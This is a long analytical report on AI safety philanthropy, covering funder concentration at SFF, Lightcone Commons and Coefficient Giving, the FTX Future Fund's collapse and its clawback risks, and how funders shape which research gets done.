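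At SFF and Lightcone Commons, a few rich donors can supply most of the money while many part-time judges choose the grants. Twelve people recommended SFF's grants in 2025, all for one donor, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve people did so again in 2026. About 40 others can make faster grants from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, who rank projects. Donors rank the evaluators or the projects, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, they pay $100,000 and $50,000 respectively for a $150,000 project they both want.

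These arrangements create about 67 part-time roles, more than Coefficient's 43 AI grantmaking posts, but they cover at most about $130 million. Some people hold more than one of these roles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI researcher Nate Soares both recommended grants for SFF in 2025 and both evaluate for Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz's post *Introducing Lightcone Commons* says he has taken part in SFF's process four times. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is a Lightcone evaluator, and the head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme. Astralis and Macroscopic are running a joint call for proposals worth about $10 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026).

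Evaluators also have limited time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz writes that he worked well beyond the required hours for SFF and still could not seriously investigate every promising application: "Substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable." Evaluators in a hurry may rely on the same reputations, so fifteen of them probably provide fewer than fifteen independent opinions.

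A commenter who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender questioned Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers. The commenter said that SFF's temporary staff allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and argued that if part-timers can do this well, Coefficient should be able to as well. The commenter could also name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. Coefficient replied that its new staff would spend much of their time headhunting, which takes far longer than judging applications, and that some good groups have funding gaps because they are looking for other funders, whose money is scarcer. If Coefficient is right, more part-time judges would help existing organisations but do less to create new ones.

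Projects that need more money also have fewer possible funders. A researcher who needs $20,000 can try several grantmakers. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, averaging about $7,200, and other funds also take applications from individuals. SFF's grants in its 2026 main round averaged about $550,000, and Macroscopic's go up to $15 million. Redwood's new grant is worth about $35 million a year, as much as SFF gave to all its grantees in 2025. An organisation of Redwood's size would struggle to replace Coefficient with any one other funder.

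### Data that would settle it

Coefficient could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing every AI grant with its donor and payment dates. That would show whether the $1 billion is one year's spending or several years' commitments, and how much comes from Good Ventures. A list of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants would clear up the next largest entry. Longview, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund would only need to publish the percentage of each pool that its largest donor supplies and say whether Moskovitz and Tuna contribute, without naming other donors.

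Manifund's Trace database could help find missing donors, since it covers $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders since 2007. However, its coverage of some funders is incomplete. It itemises only 9 per cent of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million, and it estimates the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, compared with $40 million in the bulletin.

The most useful figures would be each grantee's budget and the share of it that comes from its largest funder. Suppose ten organisations have equal budgets and Coefficient supplies half of the total. It could be paying half the costs of all ten, or all the costs of five and nothing to the rest. The HHI could be the same in both cases, but if Coefficient left, all ten organisations would have to shrink or find new money in the first case, and five would lose their whole income in the second. Only the grantees' figures would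 show which case is closer to the truth.

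## What the collapse of the FTX Future Fund did to AI safety

The FTX Future Fund gave or promised about $30 million to AI safety in 2022, perhaps a third of the field's philanthropic grants that year. It closed in November with many promised grants unpaid. By 2024 the field's total funding was well above its 2022 level, but some grantees had to stop work, and many who already had their money didn't know for months or years whether they could keep it.

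### What the fund promised and paid

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 with a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. Most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All four had made their money at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so a failure at FTX would ruin them all at once.

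By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023), which summarises reporting by Reuters. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the total had reached $160 million by 1 September. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item published that December by the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a New York Times figure of $30 million for AI safety. The AI grants in the fund's public database up to August add up to about $32 million. These figures are consistent if the fund kept making AI grants at about the same rate over the summer. But they include both money that grantees had received and money that the fund had only promised.

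DeepLearning.AI's item also gives a much larger figure, more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Of this, $500 million was FTX's investment in Anthropic rather than a grant. FTX received shares, which its bankruptcy estate could sell after the collapse without needing to ask Anthropic for the money. Treating the whole $530 million as lost AI safety funding overstates the loss almost eighteenfold.

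No complete count of AI safety grants exists for 2022, so any figure for the fund's share is an estimate. Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety that year, according to Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, a job advertisement for the programme she then led. Suppose that SFF gave $19 million, as it had in 2021, and that the Long-Term Future Fund gave $4 million, about what it gave to AI safety in 2023. The Future Fund's share is then:

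32 / (32 + 25 + 19 + 4) = 32 / 80 = 40 per cent

The $25 million excludes Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy and training. If that spending came to another $25 million, the Future Fund's share would fall to 30 per cent.

The first set of figures gives an HHI of 0.32, equivalent to 3.2 funders of equal size. That is lower than the 2025 index of 0.54, so AI safety seems to have had an unusually varied set of funders in the months before one of the two largest disappeared. The HHI did not reflect the risk of this loss because it does not measure how likely each funder is to fail.

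The fund had also spread its decisions among many people. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It checked their choices for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and typically approved them within 72 hours. This programme produced 60 of the 76 AI grants. Another 15 came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund's staff picked only one on their own initiative. Few AI safety grantees have depended less on a single official's judgement. But all the regrantors were spending the same fortune, so their independence did not protect the grants when that fortune was lost.

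### Unpaid promises

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Cotra later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "hundreds and hundreds" of people would not receive grants they had been promised, or feared having to return money they had already received.

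Most of the money was in a few large grants. Of the 262 grants and investments the Future Fund had made by mid-June, the 41 largest were for at least $500,000 each and came to $109 million. Another 119 were for less than $50,000 each and came to about $2 million. Another funder could therefore have replaced all 119 for less than the cost of an average grant among the 41 largest. But people with small grants often had the least to fall back on.

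Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge working on the philosophy of computer science, had to leave the programme when his funding from FTX fell through. PYMNTS, which also draws on Reuters, quotes him as saying that "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, at least 20 researchers at leading universities had received grants of more than $100,000 each, and university-linked projects had received more than $13 million altogether. Unlike a student living on such a grant, a professor who lost one would usually still have a salary, as the members of the Macy conferences did.

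### Money that grantees might have to give back

Grantees who had received their money could still lose it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate can demand back some of the money the company paid out beforehand and distribute it among the creditors. FTX's grantees faced two kinds of clawback claim.

The more common kind, a preference claim, covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors in full while the others get little, and the estate does not have to prove that the recipient did anything wrong. The other kind, a fraudulent transfer claim, covers the two years before the filing. The estate can argue that the company moved assets to keep them from its creditors, or that it gave money away while insolvent without getting comparable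 value in return. These claims are harder to prove, and estates tend to save them for large or irregular payments, but an honest grantee can still face one.

The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so every grant it made fell within the two-year period. Far fewer fell within the 90 days. The fund had made $132 million of its $160 million in grants by mid-June, although it may have paid some in later instalments.

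Many grantees had received their money from a charity, FTX Philanthropy, which was not bankrupt. That gave them limited protection, because a bankruptcy estate can recover money from later recipients as well as the first. Later recipients have a defence if they acted in good faith and gave something of value in return. This defence protects a grantee's landlord or employees better than the grantee, whose research is worth nothing to FTX's creditors. The court-appointed FTX Examiner (2024) reports that FTX companies had supplied all of the $10 million in the charity's accounts at two banks, and that the estate's lawyers recovered it in April 2023. Some of that money might otherwise have paid for promised grants.

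The legal process was slow. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received its money to return it by the end of the month, but did not mention the Future Fund. According to The Deep Dive's summary, none of the fund's grantees had received a formal demand by April. The lawyers worked from a list of over 1,200 donations, starting with the largest. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits of all kinds without going to court, and had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would recover. Even so, many people with grants below $50,000 had received letters.

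The estate had until November 2024 to file its claims. That month it filed over thirty lawsuits within a few days, several of them against political committees and nonprofits, as Molly White reports in her cryptocurrency newsletter. FTX left bankruptcy on 3 January 2025, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FTX Emerges from Bankruptcy Under $14+ Billion Plan* (2025). A small grantee could therefore spend two years worrying about a claim that the estate never filed.

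One of the largest known settlements involved Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects, including 80,000 Hours. It agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. The money came either from the original FTX funds or from donors who gave it for this purpose, so other donations were safe. Effective Ventures then announced that it would turn its projects into separate organisations. While they shared one legal entity, a claim over one project's grant could threaten the others.

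A long grant normally gives an organisation time to look for another funder, as the BCL's last Air Force grant did. FTX's grantees could not count on having that time, because FTX's creditors might reclaim the money. Some grantees stopped spending even money that had arrived well before the 90-day period, because they feared a claim or thought the money belonged to FTX's customers.

### Stricter funders and a damaged reputation

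Other funders raised their standards just as the fund's grantees needed new funding. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but in November 2022 Karnofsky announced a pause on most new grants in its "longtermist" programmes, which aim to improve the long-term future and include AI safety. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing commitments, make some urgent grants and protect its core grantees from damaging disruption. It expected to demand more of new projects because far less money was now available for the same kinds of work.

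But FTX was only part of the reason. Berger (2023) writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022 because the stock market fell. Open Philanthropy had already raised its standard for global health grants before FTX collapsed, and would probably have become stricter about AI safety even if FTX had survived. Cryptocurrency prices also fell sharply that year. The two funders had separate fortunes, but these were somewhat correlated because a market downturn could shrink both.

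The Long-Term Future Fund, a natural place for individuals to apply, could not easily take over either. In its April 2023 grant report, it estimated that 28 per cent of its earlier grants would not have met its new standard (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). Open Philanthropy had provided about 40 per cent of its money in 2022, so applicants rejected by one funder who then applied to the other were often asking for the same donor's money.

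The scandal also hurt effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the best ways of doing good. Many of AI safety's donors and researchers have come from this movement. William MacAskill, one of its founders, had encouraged the young Bankman-Fried to earn a fortune and give it away, and later joined the Future Fund's team. A New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald called the affair a significant setback for the movement.

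Lasting damage to AI safety in particular is harder to find. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and many leading AI scientists signed it. Open Philanthropy, one of the center's funders, counted the statement among its successes that year. Critics still bring up Bankman-Fried when they attack the field's donors. But Cotra's interviewer at 80,000 Hours attributed the growing hostility toward Open Philanthropy since 2023 to commercial interests and rival views on AI regulation, and did not mention FTX.

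### The emergency response

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, announced emergency funding on 13 November 2022, two days after the bankruptcy filing. A job-matching service for the fund's grantees followed on 21 November. Open Philanthropy, which invited applications in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, probably provided the most help.

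The call covered AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building. Open Philanthropy accepted applications from people who had never received their promised money, people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors, and people whose funding had suffered in other ways. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications, because it would judge them by the same rising standard as all others, though with some weight given to stability. Applicants could attach the proposals they had written for the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases.

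One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would promise to cover grantees if the FTX estate demanded money back. If a $100,000 grant had a 10 per cent chance of being clawed back, a guarantee would cost $10,000 on average, while replacing the grant would cost the full $100,000. But another reader pointed out that a guarantee could make lawsuits more likely, because an estate that might not bother to sue a penniless student would have good reason to sue one backed by a billionaire's foundation. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to offer such a guarantee and told worried grantees to apply for new money instead.

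Cotra had never made a grant before, but she made 50 in about six weeks. She worked only on the rescue until late January 2023. She told 80,000 Hours that the pace left no time to examine any project in depth.

Cotra had to step in because the people who used to run Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme had left, some of them for the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund. One was Nick Beckstead, who had led the team before he became the Future Fund's chief executive. FTX had thus weakened Open Philanthropy before collapsing. As late as October 2023, the team consisted of Cotra and a colleague who had joined the week before. She thought that with more staff it could easily double its grants, so by then a shortage of grantmakers was holding back technical AI safety at least as much as a shortage of money.

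Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a total for the rescue. Someone asked under the call five months later how much it had paid, but nobody answered. The only clear figure is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy gave to individual grantees of the Future Fund for career transitions. It listed its grants to organisations separately. According to Cotra's figures, her technical AI safety programme recommended about $50 million in grants between January 2022 and October 2023. That sum also covered ordinary grants, so the technical AI safety part of the rescue must have cost considerably less.

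### AI safety funding before and after

If the collapse reduced total AI safety funding, the drop should appear in 2023. The table gives the available figures in millions of dollars, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient | SFF | Long-Term Future Fund | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Below 25 | 19 | — | 0 |
| 2022 | 25 | — | — | About 30 |
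| 2023 | 46 | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 168 | 41 | 5–6 | 0 |
| 2025 | 351 | 35 | 1.2 | 0 |

In the Open Philanthropy column, the figures for 2021 and 2022 cover only technical research, the 2023 figure covers AI safety grants in general, and the 2024 and 2025 figures add security and field-building. Some of the increase, particularly between 2023 and 2024, therefore comes from broader definitions. SFF's 2023 figure covers only AI safety, while its other figures cover all its grants. Large multi-year grants also make single years look better or worse than they were for the people doing the work.

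A fairer comparison of 2022 and 2023 uses technical grants in both years. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had again recommended about $25 million. Adding SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund gives roughly $60 million for 2023, compared with the estimated $80 million for 2022. AI safety may therefore have lost about a quarter of its philanthropic funding for a year. The figure is rough because the 2022 estimate assumes that SFF's giving had not changed since 2021, and the 2023 estimate leaves out Open Philanthropy's recommendations from the last weeks of the year.

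The Future Fund had promised far more than it paid. Many people expected it to go on to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some had chosen careers or started projects because of this. If it would have given that much, the field lost much more in future income than the $30 million. But nobody knows how much of that money would have gone to AI safety, and FTX never had it legitimately.

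### What happened to individual grantees

A few of the fund's grantees, and other groups with FTX money, left enough of a record to follow.

| Recipient | Money from FTX | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Korbinian Kettnaker | Doctoral funding that fell through | Left his programme at Cambridge |
| AI Impacts | $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers | Received $341,000 from SFF in 2023 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | SFF gave its model-testing team $325,000 in 2023 |
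| Center for AI Safety | Reportedly $6.5 million | Received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 |
| Longview Philanthropy | A grant to distribute to others | Directed just over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $750,000 | Short of money in 2023, replaced by a new fund in 2026 |
| Effective Ventures | About $26.8 million | Repaid it and began to split up |

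AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI progress, is the clearest case of recovery. In 2023 it received more from SFF than the Future Fund had given it for the survey. SFF might have supported AI Impacts anyway, so the money was not necessarily a replacement for the lost grant.

ARC, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, also carried on. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* states that ARC voluntarily returned its grant on moral grounds, and that the estate investigated the $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. The wiki's own check found that the page it cites supports neither claim, so both need better evidence. If ARC did return the money, it did so without a court order. An organisation with other supporters can afford that more easily than a student can.

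The Long-Term Future Fund did worse. In September 2023 one of its managers estimated a funding shortfall of $450,000 a month over the next six months, and the fund's giving fell sharply in 2025. FTX's collapse is unlikely to be the main cause, because the fund had received less than $1 million from FTX, and its relationship with Open Philanthropy, a much bigger source of its money, changed in 2023.

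Most of the organisations in this group survived, and the one student did not finish his degree. The overall rate of closure was probably higher than the table suggests, particularly among individuals. Well-known groups publish accounts and appear in grant databases, whereas someone who gave up a six-month project and took another job leaves no record.

### Why the episode is a limited test

Open Philanthropy's survival is the biggest reason for caution in drawing lessons from the collapse. It funded AI safety at least about as heavily as the Future Fund had, worked in the same areas and could judge the same projects. Even with its assets down by almost half, it recommended over $650 million across all its causes in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021. The collapse shows what happened when AI safety lost one big funder and kept another, but the effect of losing Open Philanthropy is untested.

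The Future Fund was also very new, which probably made its loss easier to absorb. Many organisations had managed without it a year earlier, and few can have built a large permanent staff on its grants in under nine months. The BCL, by contrast, had relied on AFOSR for a decade by the time it lost that support, and had let its other sponsorship lapse.

On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Interest in AI safety grew quickly, and so did funding for it. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million over two years for AI safety research, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. That autumn and winter, OpenAI and an industry group of AI companies each announced $10 million for safety research. These sums more than made up for the Future Fund's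 $30 million, but most of the new money did not go to the people who had lost the fund's grants. Without ChatGPT, total funding might have taken much longer to recover.

These limits leave the fund's effect on the whole field uncertain. The recovery is evidence against the idea that losing any large funder must ruin a field. It is little evidence against Lewars's more specific worry about organisations that get most of their money from one funder and could not find another, because few of the Future Fund's grantees had been in that position for long.

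The evidence about individual grantees is stronger because it does not depend on how total funding changed. People who lived on one grant were financially vulnerable even when the sums were small and other funders wanted to help. Six weeks is a fast response time for a foundation, but a grantee's rent may be due sooner. Having many grantmakers also does not protect a field if their common donor fails, since more than 100 regrantors lost their budgets on the same day. Neither finding depends on ChatGPT or on the fund's age.

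The rescue depended on luck as well as goodwill. Open Philanthropy still had money, and someone on its staff understood technical AI safety and could drop her other work. The BCL spent two years sending proposals to officials who had never heard of cybernetics, whereas the Future Fund's grantees could approach a funder that already believed in their field and often knew them. That probably mattered as much as the amount of money the funder had.

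### Grantee data that would settle more

The most useful record would be a list of every AI safety grant the Future Fund approved, with the amount promised, the amount paid, the dates of payment and the amount later returned. Open Philanthropy could add how many people answered its call, how many it funded and how much it paid in total. The grantees' budgets for 2021 to 2025 would show how much each relied on FTX and whether it found other money.

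With those dates, researchers could compare grantees who were paid in October 2022 with those who expected payment in late November. The order of payment probably had little to do with the quality of the work, and both groups faced the same stricter funders and the same rise in interest after ChatGPT. If far more of the unpaid grantees closed, the missing money would be the likely reason. Researchers would have to exclude or separately count October payments that grantees returned or froze for fear of a clawback.

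The groups might be too small to give a precise answer. If 2 of 20 paid grantees closed and 5 of 20 unpaid ones did, the difference could easily be due to chance. The rejected applicants from the open call are a larger comparison group, since the fund turned down more than 1,600 applications. Those it nearly accepted would show how similar projects fared without ever expecting its money.

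## How far funders decide what is researched

While a funder is still giving money, it can choose topics by calling for some kinds of work and rejecting others. Or it can choose researchers and let them pick the topics. Applicants can also adapt by proposing what they expect the funder to like. This is the hardest of the three to detect, because a researcher who drops an idea before writing it up leaves no rejected proposal.

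### The Macy Foundation chose people

Fremont-Smith wanted the Macy conferences to get researchers from different disciplines talking to each other. He also cared about mental health, and with Frank and Mead he was active in the movement that founded the World Federation for Mental Health in 1948. Steve Heims's history *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) connects the meetings with that movement, though Müller thinks the book sometimes ties the group too closely to American politics.

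The foundation's interest in mental health doesn't seem to have restricted the topics much. Von Foerster presented a theory of memory based on quantum mechanics in 1949. Ashby later presented a model of how a system keeps itself stable, and Bigelow vehemently disputed that it was any use.

Invitations mattered more, because an invitation could make someone's career. Von Foerster's book on memory had sold badly in Vienna, but McCulloch read it, hoped it would solve some of his own research problems and invited him. Von Foerster was soon editing the group's proceedings, and McCulloch's support helped him get a post at Illinois. In this case, though, a grantee chose whom to invite, not a foundation officer.

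John Marks's *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979), which draws on CIA files released under the Freedom of Information Act, supports Umpleby's statement that CIA money passed through the Macy Foundation. It names the foundation as a channel for the agency's LSD research money, but only for a year or two. A hidden donor can still choose topics and people, even though researchers who don't know who it is can't adapt to its wishes.

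### The Air Force, bionics and the BCL's freedom

Around 1960 the Air Force took up bionics, the attempt to analyse biological processes, formalise them and reproduce them in machines. The BCL's work fitted this interest well. The project titles on Müller's grant list differ by sponsor. Air Force units at Wright-Patterson in Ohio paid for a study of hearing in mammals and two projects on a machine for analysing signals. AFOSR paid for "systems with mind-like behavior" and for Günther's work on logics with more than two truth values. The Army paid for a project on movement notation.

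It looks as if the units that developed equipment chose topics close to their own work, while AFOSR backed people it trusted. But titles are weak evidence, because applicants write them with the sponsor in mind.

The lab's publications are better evidence. They have just over 100 authors and cover subjects from biochemistry to musical composition and dance. Müller estimates that the lab published more immediately usable results in its early years than later. If the Air Force had been pushing the lab towards applications, one would expect the opposite.

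The lab also took in people who had fitted badly elsewhere. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana had not got on well at MIT. At the BCL he worked on an article that led towards his theory of autopoiesis, which treats living things as systems that continually produce their own parts. A military office probably would not have asked for that work. Maturana later described the BCL's groups as working under von Foerster's "inspiration and protection". Much of the power to choose people had therefore passed from the sponsor to the lab's director.

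The BCL's proposals changed most when money ran short. From 1970 they stressed social usefulness, and the largest went to NSF's new programme for national needs. This looks like adaptation to funders, though von Foerster later said that social applications had attracted him "quite early on", so he may have been using an existing interest to attract funding.

Wiener refused to help with weapons, but he did not reject all military money. In his letter "A Scientist Rebels", published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947, he declined to send a wartime report to a scientist working on guided missiles and said he did not expect to publish any more work that militarists could use to do damage. He stayed at MIT, where the armed services funded the laboratory that housed his work on communications.

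Refusing was much easier for Wiener, a professor with a secure salary, than it would have been for a BCL student living on an Air Force contract. His refusal did little to keep cybernetics away from the military, because the Air Force funded other cyberneticians.

### How much went to evaluations

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), a LessWrong post based on a few hours of sorting Open Philanthropy's public grants, found $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024. About $19 million of this (68 per cent) went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do and how they behave. Most of those grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Open Philanthropy's funding for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

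The 68 per cent figure may well be too high for the full year. The author classified most grants by their names alone. Someone replying from Open Philanthropy's side agreed with most of the analysis, but pointed out that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet on the website. If the missing grants came to $22 million and included no evaluations, the share would drop to 38 per cent ($19 million of $50 million). Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy also paid for training and field-building through a separate programme.

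The 80 per cent fall is also doubtful. It implies that Open Philanthropy gave about $45 million to technical work other than evaluations in 2022 ($9 million / 0.2). Cotra put all of that year's technical recommendations at about $25 million, so the two counts must use different definitions or dates.

The analysis is still good evidence that one call can change the mix of funded work. The reply confirmed that many of the year's technical grants came from the call. It defended the choice on the grounds that results showing what models can do, and how fast they are improving, might persuade people to invest in safeguards. The analysis expressed the fear that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. This disagreement is about whether the funder chose well. Neither it nor the grant list shows whether the researchers would otherwise have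 worked on something else.

Open Philanthropy's next big technical call, in February 2025, was broader, offering about $40 million for research in 21 areas, from attacks on models' safeguards to interpretability and theory. The large 2026 grants that Manifund names also suggest a shift away from benchmarks. They include $160 million for the alignment organisation Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which is known for its work on control. Resolution's grant alone is over eight times the $19 million that the 2024 analysis counted for evaluations. Nobody seems to have sorted the 2025 and 2026 grants by topic in the same way, and the public database would be a poor source for doing so because it lacks the Resolution and Redwood grants.

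Coefficient has also changed how it looks for projects. By November 2026, its open calls covered training, events and similar work. Through Project Tailwind, it also asked founders to start organisations and listed the initiatives it wanted, with funding from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient said it wanted to do more "proactive" grantmaking to fill the most important gaps it sees. A researcher who has an unlisted idea and doesn't want to start an organisation has few obvious ways to apply.

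Smaller funders also choose topics. The $10 million funding call from Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic concerns "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China that can still affect how AI develops. It sets out what those countries should do, which projects the funders want and which they won't support. Adding funders would therefore give researchers more lists of topics to choose from, but funders would still decide what is on them.

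### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

In SFF's 2026 main round, recommenders in three tracks considered the same applications, which made the round close to an experiment in who gets to choose. Shapira (2026), a Main Track recommender, told possible applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that what gets funded "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities", with the risk of human extinction from AI at the top. The Freedom Track asked how to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track asked how AI could empower the disempowered. Advice like this helps applicants, but it also encourages them to adapt to the funder's priorities.

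The planned budgets come from *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) and Manifund, and the results from Manifund.

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Planned, $ million | Recommended, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None (a computed average) | — | 10.40 |

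The Freedom Track received about half the money, nearly eight times its planned maximum. The recommenders could not have arranged this by themselves. The total budget and each recommender's share are settled only at the end, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by another Main Track recommender, and the process is designed to keep power with the donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz therefore seem to have strongly preferred the choices of the track's three recommenders. Each track could recommend any eligible application, so this half of the money may not all have gone to work on freedom.

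The post criticizes the process as slow and a bad experience for both applicants and recommenders. Funding decisions come five months after the application deadline. The recommenders' work took much longer than the 30 hours SFF had told them to expect. One step gave them an hour, or 18 to 24 seconds per application, to glance at 150–200 applications and rate each from 0 to 4. The author doesn't think they read a single application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

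Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided up the detailed work. Mowshowitz, who took part in the same round, thought the criticisms were valid but was positive about the process overall. Having so little time per application probably favours people the recommenders already know.

SFC's role caused a more serious dispute. The post mentions confusing new policies meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. Another recommender replied that SFF had suggested not writing about the recommender's greatest concern until SFF had a final policy in September. That month SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended.

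SFC consulted outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC invited organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. Nine took part, and each could give a positive opinion, a negative one or none. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

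Early messages to recommenders described a panel that voted on grants and could veto them. SFC now says this description was a mistake and that the panel's opinions were never binding. It typically tells recommenders how many opinions were positive or negative, but only its staff and the donors see who gave them.

It is sensible to ask organisations that know the work, and secrecy lets them be frank. But some panel members may compete with the applicants for money or influence, and an applicant can't answer an objection from an organisation whose name is secret. Even a non-binding opinion can decide a grant if SFC is unsure.

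SFC also says that it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, or to collaborate with people who spread messages advocating violence. In October SFF withdrew a recommendation to one researcher, citing public statements that it called contrary to its values, not the proposed research. Future applicants now know that they can lose a grant over advocacy and public remarks, and some may become more cautious than SFC intends.

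### Coefficient Giving's shares in AI companies

A funder that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to prefer some research and some policies. Coefficient makes investments as well as grants, and on 22 October 2026 it announced a policy meant to deal with this conflict of interest. According to Manifund, when Coefficient or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity business, the shares now go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation.

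The policy removes the most direct conflict of interest. Suppose Coefficient invested in a company that tests AI models and also funded a think tank that wanted to make such tests compulsory. If the tests became compulsory and the company's shares rose, Coefficient would previously have profited, but under the new policy the gain would pay for mosquito nets.

A weaker version of the conflict could remain. Coefficient already supports AMF, so if the donated shares did well, it might give AMF less cash and spend the difference elsewhere. The sums are large enough to matter, since AMF expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, according to its page on the arrangement, which Manifund cites. The words "by default" also leave room for exceptions.

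Moskovitz himself invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year so that any large return would go to philanthropy. They no longer stand to get richer from it, but their giving can still grow with Anthropic's value, which reached $1.5 trillion when the company listed its shares, according to the news story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The October policy appears to cover Coefficient's investments, not this older stake.

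Rules about shares cannot remove personal ties. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these links and discloses that Coefficient is the outlet's primary funder. This is modest evidence that a main funder can tolerate awkward coverage, but much of the specialist reporting on the field depends on the same money.

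### Whether applicants can go elsewhere

Funders can reply that selecting projects is their job, since no foundation can support everything, and that applicants they refuse can ask another funder. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued similarly about right-of-centre AI policy work. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some of this work, but Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He said the main shortage was of promising projects, not money. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that his team had too few people, but he was also surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it found.

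These statements come from people who saw the proposals, so they deserve some weight. But a shortage of proposals would also occur if researchers adapted to funders' preferences. Few researchers will spend weeks writing a proposal on a topic they believe a funder dislikes, so the funder will see little good work on it. Some people on AI safety forums complain that researchers who would rather do theory take experimental jobs because those are the jobs on offer. The complaint rests on a few anecdotes, but these researchers would never appear among the refused applicants.

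Whether researchers can go elsewhere also depends on how much money is open to applicants. Manifund's list marks six of its 13 funders as taking general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. These six are expected to give $142 million in 2026, about 8 per cent of the $1,852 million total. The true share is higher, since Coefficient accepts applications under its own calls. Even so, most of the money seems to go to projects that grantmakers have sought out or to subjects they have announced.

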